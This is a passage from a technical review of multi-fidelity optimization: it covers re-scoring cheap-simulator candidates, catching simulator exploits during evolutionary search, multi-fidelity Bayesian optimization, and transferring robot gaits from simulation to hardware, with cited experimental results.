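Re-scoring can remove bad candidates from the fast simulator's list, but it can't add good ones that are missing. If a design is excellent because of an effect that the fast simulator leaves out, and it therefore gets an ordinary score, an engineer who re-scores only the top 1% will almost certainly miss it. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, for example, might never have been tested on a real chip if a simulator of ideal logic gates had screened the candidates first.

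*Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* used docking to screen approved drugs against four bacterial proteins. Docking favoured large molecules and ranked the same few at the top for unrelated proteins. Trimethoprim and novobiocin, two antibiotics known to work, bind through small and very specific networks of contacts. Docking ranked them in the middle of the library, so a normal screen would not have re-scored them. The choice of second test also mattered. Checking whether a molecule stayed in place during a longer simulation didn't pick out the known drugs, but checking whether particular hydrogen bonds lasted did so for three of the four proteins.

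Engineers can easily miss this failure, because re-scoring only the top designs gives no information about the rest. Flynn found that estimates of regret based only on the designs that the fast simulator ranked highest were always too low, because the best design was often not among them.

One remedy is to re-score some randomly chosen candidates. If a class of designs makes up 5% of the candidates and the cheap simulator underrates all of them, 50 random picks have a 92% chance of including at least one. The engineer could then notice the error and correct it. Random picks are unlikely to find a single rare design, though, because 50 picks out of 50,000 have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

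Quality-diversity search offers a better remedy if the engineer has chosen suitable features. The engineer can re-score the best candidate in each cell of the archive, so an unusual gait gets an accurate evaluation even if thousands of ordinary gaits outscore it. For the six-legged robot's archive, this would take about 13,000 accurate evaluations. Unusual candidates can still be lost if the system filters by score before it measures behaviour. The optimization programs that had to reach the top 20% in a short test were also going into a MAP-Elites archive, but the system measured their behaviour only after they had passed, so a program with new behaviour and a poor early score never got a cell.

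### Exploits that take over before the check

In the worked example, the search drew its candidates independently, so five exploits among 50,000 remained five. An evolutionary search would generate new candidates from those five, so the exploits could multiply. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found, the exploit filled the top 69 places, so re-scoring the top 50 would have revealed the problem but found no valid program. If a third of 50,000 candidates share an exploit, there are nearly 17,000 of them, far more than 500 accurate evaluations can cover. Checking further down the list may not help much, because the search stopped improving its valid candidates when the exploits became dominant.

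The same 500 accurate evaluations would be more useful during the search. If the engineer re-scores the top ten candidates after every 1,000 fast evaluations, they allow 50 checks. An exploit can then spread for at most about 1,000 evaluations before a check can catch it. When one does, the engineer can remove the exploiting candidate and its descendants, or stop to repair the simulator.

Flynn tested a similar alarm, which re-scored a sample of the current best designs during the search and went off if the two simulators ranked them too differently. When set to give false alarms at most 20% of the time, it detected 14% to 68% of the real problems, depending on the library and the reference score. Flynn tuned the alarm on the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new problems. Acting on it still improved the final design in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, using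 those accurate evaluations to look for designs would have worked better.

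## Methods that choose which simulator to run next

Some methods decide after each evaluation which simulator to run next, whereas re-scoring always runs the fast simulator first and the accurate one afterwards. These methods use the accurate results to correct or avoid the fast simulator's errors during the search. In robotics, the accurate evaluation is often a test on the physical robot.

### One model for two simulators

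Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization combines a statistical model with a rule for choosing evaluations. The model predicts accurate scores from the results of both simulators. A widely used version, which van Rijn and colleagues credit to Kennedy and O'Hagan, assumes that for a design *x*

accurate score(*x*) = *ρ* × cheap score(*x*) + *δ*(*x*),

where *ρ* is a fixed number and *δ* is a correction that varies from design to design. One Gaussian process models the cheap score and another models the correction.

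Suppose *ρ* is 1, and a gait scores 0.8 in the fast simulator but 0.5 in the accurate one. The correction for that gait is −0.3, and the model predicts nearly the same correction for similar gaits. If a close neighbour scores 0.9 in the fast simulator, the model predicts that it will score about 0.6 in the accurate one. For a very different gait, these scores provide almost no information about the correction, so the prediction is very uncertain.

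The faster simulator can therefore be badly wrong and still be useful, as long as its error changes gradually from one design to the next. An isolated exploit doesn't meet this condition, because the error is huge for one design and absent for similar ones.

The rule then chooses a candidate and a simulator together. For each pair, it estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about which design is best, and divides that by the time the run takes. Suppose a simulation takes 1 second and would remove 0.1 units of uncertainty, while a physical test takes 30 seconds and would remove 1.5. The simulation removes 0.1 units per second and the test only 0.05, so the rule chooses the simulation. After several simulations, the next one might remove only 0.02 units, which would make the physical test the better choice.

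### Balancing a pendulum

*Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to a motorized cart that has to keep a pendulum upright. Two parameters determined the controller. The score, for which lower is better, measured how far the cart and pendulum strayed from rest, how fast they moved and how much voltage the motor used. The costs in the rule were the times each test took, 30 seconds for a physical test and 1 second for a simulation.

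Their model had *ρ* = 1 and initially attributed only 4% of the variance in a controller's real score to the part that the simulator could reveal, and the other 96% to the simulator's error. A simulation could remove at most 4% of the variance for that controller in 1 second, while a physical test could remove nearly all of it in 30 seconds, or about 3.3% per second. This comparison is rough, because the actual rule measures uncertainty about which controller is best, but it shows why a poor simulator can still be worth running if it is 30 times faster.

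In the run they describe in detail, the search began with nine simulations, which identified unstable controllers without any physical tests. It then tested the tenth controller on the real cart, ran three more simulations, and did a second physical test. A fixed two-stage search couldn't have returned to the simulator after the first physical test.

Marco and colleagues ran the mixed search ten times and compared it with ten runs of a Bayesian search that used only physical tests. The mixed search needed an average of 2.7 physical tests and 11.9 simulations, which took about 93 seconds to evaluate. The physical-only search needed an average of 3.5 tests, which took 105 seconds. The mixed search was only slightly faster, but it found a stable controller in all ten runs, while the physical-only search failed in four.

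The mixed search's final controllers also scored 33% better on average. A failure counted as a score of 0.06, about three times the score of the good controller from the detailed run, so the four failures probably account for most of this difference. Marco and colleagues also used some initial experiments to choose the model's settings, and the averages don't appear to include those experiments.

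### How good the cheap simulator has to be

In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) studied when it helps to mix a less accurate source with an accurate one, by varying the cost and accuracy of the less accurate source. They used two standard mathematical test functions, Branin and Park, and three chemistry problems. The discount in the table measures how much mixing saved compared with using only the accurate source, and is negative where mixing was worse. *R*<sup>2</sup> measures how well the less accurate scores match the accurate ones, with 1 for a perfect match. Where rules for choosing evaluations gave different results, the table shows the better one.

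| Problem | Cheap cost as a share of accurate cost | *R*<sup>2</sup> | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.1 | over 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Branin, worse source | 0.5 | under 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park | 0.1 | over 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Park, worse source | 0.5 | under 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Energy of dissolving | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
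| Polarizability, worse source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the other type of rule gave a discount of −1. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend mixing cheap and accurate evaluations only when a cheap one costs less than about a tenth as much as an accurate one and *R*<sup>2</sup> is above 0.8. They changed cost and accuracy together in these examples, but a wider set of runs on the two test functions showed that each matters separately.

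This advice seems strict compared with the re-scoring example, in which a fast simulator with a correlation of only 0.5 was still very useful. In that example, the accurate simulator took 100 times as long to run, and the alternative was to draw candidates at random and score them accurately. A Bayesian search that uses only the accurate simulator is much harder to beat, because it uses every result to choose the next candidate.

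Even a high correlation between an approximate simulator and an accurate one does not guarantee that the approximate one is worth running. Van Rijn and colleagues fitted a joint model to both kinds of evaluation and measured how much each additional evaluation improved its predictions, averaged over many combinations of the two. Their figures imply that one accurate evaluation was worth roughly 30 approximate ones on a test function called Booth, three on Park, two on a function that describes water flow through a borehole, and slightly less than one on Currin. If an accurate evaluation takes 10 times as much computation as an approximate one, an engineer should therefore run additional accurate evaluations for Booth and additional approximate ones for the other three. Van Rijn and colleagues propose estimating this ratio by refitting the model to subsets of the first results, which requires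 no new evaluations.

More recent benchmarks also give mixed results. In *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026), only one of three mixed methods clearly beat accurate-only search on a version of Branin, while the other two made about as much progress as accurate-only search on average. On a function with more parameters, the initial data covered the design space too thinly to reliably show how the two sources were related. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) tested joint models on a one-parameter problem where the less accurate sources correlated with the accurate one at only 0.64 and 0.42. Two standard joint models predicted the accurate score about as well as a model that ignored the less accurate sources, even though one of those sources supplied 250 results.

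The benefit of mixing accurate and approximate evaluations also depends on the length of the search. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues found that it disappeared when the target was either very easy or the exact optimum. A few accurate evaluations can reach an easy target, and near the optimum the differences between designs may be smaller than the errors in the approximate evaluations.

All this guidance relies on averages over the design space, so a simulator with a rare but large bug can still pass the test for *R*<sup>2</sup>. A mixed search is safe from such a bug if it returns the best design that the accurate simulator has scored, but it can still return a design that exploits the bug if it chooses by predicted score. Marco and colleagues chose their final controller by predicted score, but then tested it on the real cart.

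### When the cheap source is irrelevant

A mixed search can do worse than one that runs only the accurate simulator. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, using a six-parameter test function. They paired it first with a biased version of itself and then with an unrelated function, and each evaluation of either substitute used a fifth as much of the search budget as an accurate one. The mixed search converged faster than accurate-only search when the substitute was the biased version, but with the unrelated function it never found designs as good as those from accurate-only search.

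They suspect that the mixed search used too much of its budget establishing that the two functions were unrelated. When they raised the cost of the useless source to 0.8 times that of the accurate one, one mixed method still used 82% of its budget on the useless source, and another used 42%. Dividing the expected information by cost doesn't prevent this, because the joint model supplies the estimate of expected information. If the model wrongly links the two functions, it overestimates how much a lower-cost evaluation would reveal.

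Their remedy runs a cautious search alongside the mixed one. In every round, the cautious search proposes a candidate for the accurate simulator, and the program follows that proposal unless two conditions hold:

1. The joint model can already predict the accurate score of the proposed candidate with little uncertainty.
2. The evaluation that the mixed search wants to run offers enough information for its cost.

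If both conditions hold, the program runs the simulation chosen by the mixed search. It also gives the cautious search the model's prediction for the proposed candidate, as if the accurate simulator had produced it. The cautious search can then continue almost as it would have without the faster simulator.

Mikkola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result is at most slightly worse than that of accurate-only search, given one extra accurate evaluation. They acknowledge that the permitted loss grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so the guarantee is useful only early in the search. They also acknowledge that the proof assumes the joint model correctly describes how the sources are related, and an engineer with an untested simulator can't know whether it does.

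In experiments, the remedy mostly worked. With the unrelated function, the cautious version's results stayed close to those of a search using only the accurate source. On a task with three fast sources, ordinary mixed methods made about 40% of their evaluations in sources that were irrelevant or not worth their running time, and the cautious version largely avoided these. Caution has a drawback when the fast source is good. On a machine-learning task with an excellent fast source, one cautious method led its ordinary counterpart during the first half of the budget and then fell behind.

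### Changing the accuracy during evolution

Many evolutionary optimizers use scores only to rank the candidates in each round. Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez (2023), in *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to Solve Black-Box Optimization Problems*, therefore look for the fastest simulator setting that still gives nearly the right ranking. Their method needs a setting that trades accuracy for speed, such as the length of a time step.

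1. Take a sample of the current candidates, usually ten, and score them at full accuracy and at a setting halfway between the cheapest and the costliest.
2. Compare the two rankings. If their rank correlation is above 0.95, try a cheaper setting, and otherwise a costlier one. Each step halves the range that remains.
3. After four steps, score all the candidates at the chosen setting.
4. Repeat the check when the spread of scores in the population changes markedly.

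The spread of scores matters because an error of 0.1 can easily reverse the order of candidates that score 1.00 and 1.01, but not of those that score 1 and 2. Candidates become more alike as a search converges, so the required accuracy tends to rise. To limit overhead, the checks can use at most about a quarter of the computing time.

Echevarrieta and colleagues tried the method on four problems. For wind-farm layouts, it needed on average 46% of the usual time to reach the same quality, and for a simulated swimming robot it needed 53%. For turbine design, it helped only during the first 70% of the run. After that, the ordinary search had enough time to converge at full accuracy, and the method ended with slightly worse designs.

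A fixed setting sometimes did even better. In a search for a formula that fits a set of points, scoring each formula on fewer points gave the usual quality in 24% of the usual time. But Echevarrieta and colleagues identified that setting by running the whole search at many settings, which takes far more time than the setting saves.

A sample of ten will probably miss a rare exploit. If the exploit becomes more common, its high scores should change the spread of scores and trigger a new check, whose sample is more likely to include it.

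### Learning where to trust the simulator

The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux uses physical tests to learn which simulated results to trust, without correcting the simulator. Mouret and colleagues explain that recognizing unreliable results can be much easier than repairing the simulator. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. Correcting this requires better contact physics, but a simple limit on the robot's body height is enough to identify the affected gaits.

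They tested the approach on the four-legged robot with two gait parameters. For each physical test, they compared the robot's path with its simulated path. The program then estimated how well the simulator would predict other gaits, using three features of their simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. Its estimate for a new gait was a weighted average of the physical test results, with more weight for tests of similar gaits.

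The evolutionary search favoured gaits with a long simulated distance and a high estimated accuracy. It simulated about 8,000 gaits, 40 in each of 200 rounds. Every 20 rounds, the robot tried the gait that differed most from the rest, so the physical tests, about ten in all, covered different kinds of behaviour. At the end, the program chose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose estimated accuracy exceeded a set minimum.

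The simulator was off by less than 10% for these gaits, while Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis put its error for the best gait from simulation alone at more than 100%. The new gaits also carried the real robot farther than those from any other method in the comparison, including a search with 20 tests directly on the robot. A surrogate model that predicted the real distance, instead of the simulator's accuracy, was not significantly better than that direct search. Ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot improved the gaits from ordinary simulation, but they remained much worse than the new ones.

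The approach did not find the best gait available on the real robot. It can also miss gaits that work unexpectedly well, because it counts any mismatch between simulation and reality against a gait. It penalizes a gait that works far better on the floor than in the simulator just as much as if the gait had failed.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis suggest that future simulators should report a confidence level with each score. A simulator could estimate this by running the same gait with several levels of friction and measuring how much the distance varies, although this can't reveal physics that the simulator leaves out.

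### Choosing among thousands of gaits after damage

In their damage-recovery experiments, Cully and his colleagues built an archive of varied behaviors in simulation before running any physical tests. The simulated six-legged robot was intact, so the reality gap included the damage as well as the simulator's ordinary errors. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that about a dozen physical tests were still enough to recover from every kind of damage they tried.

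The robot used Bayesian optimization to choose among the stored gaits. As in the joint model, it predicted each gait's speed as the simulated speed plus a correction learned from physical tests. Suppose the most promising gait has a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05 on the damaged robot, so its correction is −0.25. If another gait is similar enough that the model uses a correlation of 0.8 between their corrections, its predicted speed falls by 0.20. Predictions for gaits that use the legs very differently hardly change, so the robot tries one of those next.

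This works only because the archive contains gaits that fail for different reasons. An ordinary optimizer might have produced thousands of versions of one fast gait that all need the broken leg, so testing a second version after the first had failed would be almost pointless. If each kind of gait independently had a 30% chance of working on the damaged robot, testing eight different kinds would find one that works 94% of the time, while testing eight near-copies would succeed only about 30% of the time.

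The archive's features also suited the problem well, because they described each foot's contact with the ground, so the archive included gaits that barely used a given leg. If Cully and his colleagues had sorted gaits by step frequency alone, the archive might have contained few gaits that could do without the damaged leg. Adding more features does not always help, because behaviour with many dimensions is hard to divide into cells, as *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) points out.

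Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe two further projects that kept a varied collection of gaits. In one, researchers combined the transferability approach with a quality-diversity search and needed only a few short physical tests to produce gaits that took a six-legged robot to every point within its reach. In the other, a damaged robot planned its route using simulated gaits and updated its predictions as it walked, so it could recover while taking its surroundings into account.

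### One optimum or many designs

Most multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization searches for a single best design. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) judges each method by the gap between the best design it scored accurately and the true optimum, and the search in *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* also returns one design. The rule Marco and colleagues used scores a simulation only by how much it reveals about the location of the best controller. Once the model gives a region a very low probability of containing that controller, the rule scores further simulations there low, however unusual the region's designs are. Echevarrieta and colleagues also report only the quality of the best solution, so their results don't show whether scoring with less computation changed the variety in the population.

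Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, used nearly the same rule to look for many results instead of one. They looked for conditions that would make a trained controller break a safety limit, such as letting a pole balanced on a moving cart tilt more than nine degrees. Searching with simulators of different accuracy found about as many failures as using only the accurate one, and on the cart task it needed roughly 10–20% fewer accurate simulations.

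This is weak evidence that mixing simulators preserves variety. Shahrooei and colleagues counted failures but not kinds of failure, and 20 failures could all be slight variations on one. They also assumed that their less accurate simulators ran five times faster than the accurate one, but they made them by adding noise to the accurate simulator or rounding its numbers, neither of which would produce that speedup. The driving-software tests of Sorokin and colleagues are better evidence, because the method that used both simulators found the most types of failure in those tests.

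The search narrows more because of its goal than because it uses two simulators. BOP-Elites, for example, rates a candidate by its expected improvement over all the cells of an archive. An engineer could combine that rating with a joint model of both simulators and divide it by the compute each one uses, so that the search would run the accurate simulator where doing so improved the archive most. The model would then have to correct the less accurate simulator's behavioural features as well as its scores, because a gait that appears to lift a foot but actually drags it would otherwise be put in the wrong cell.
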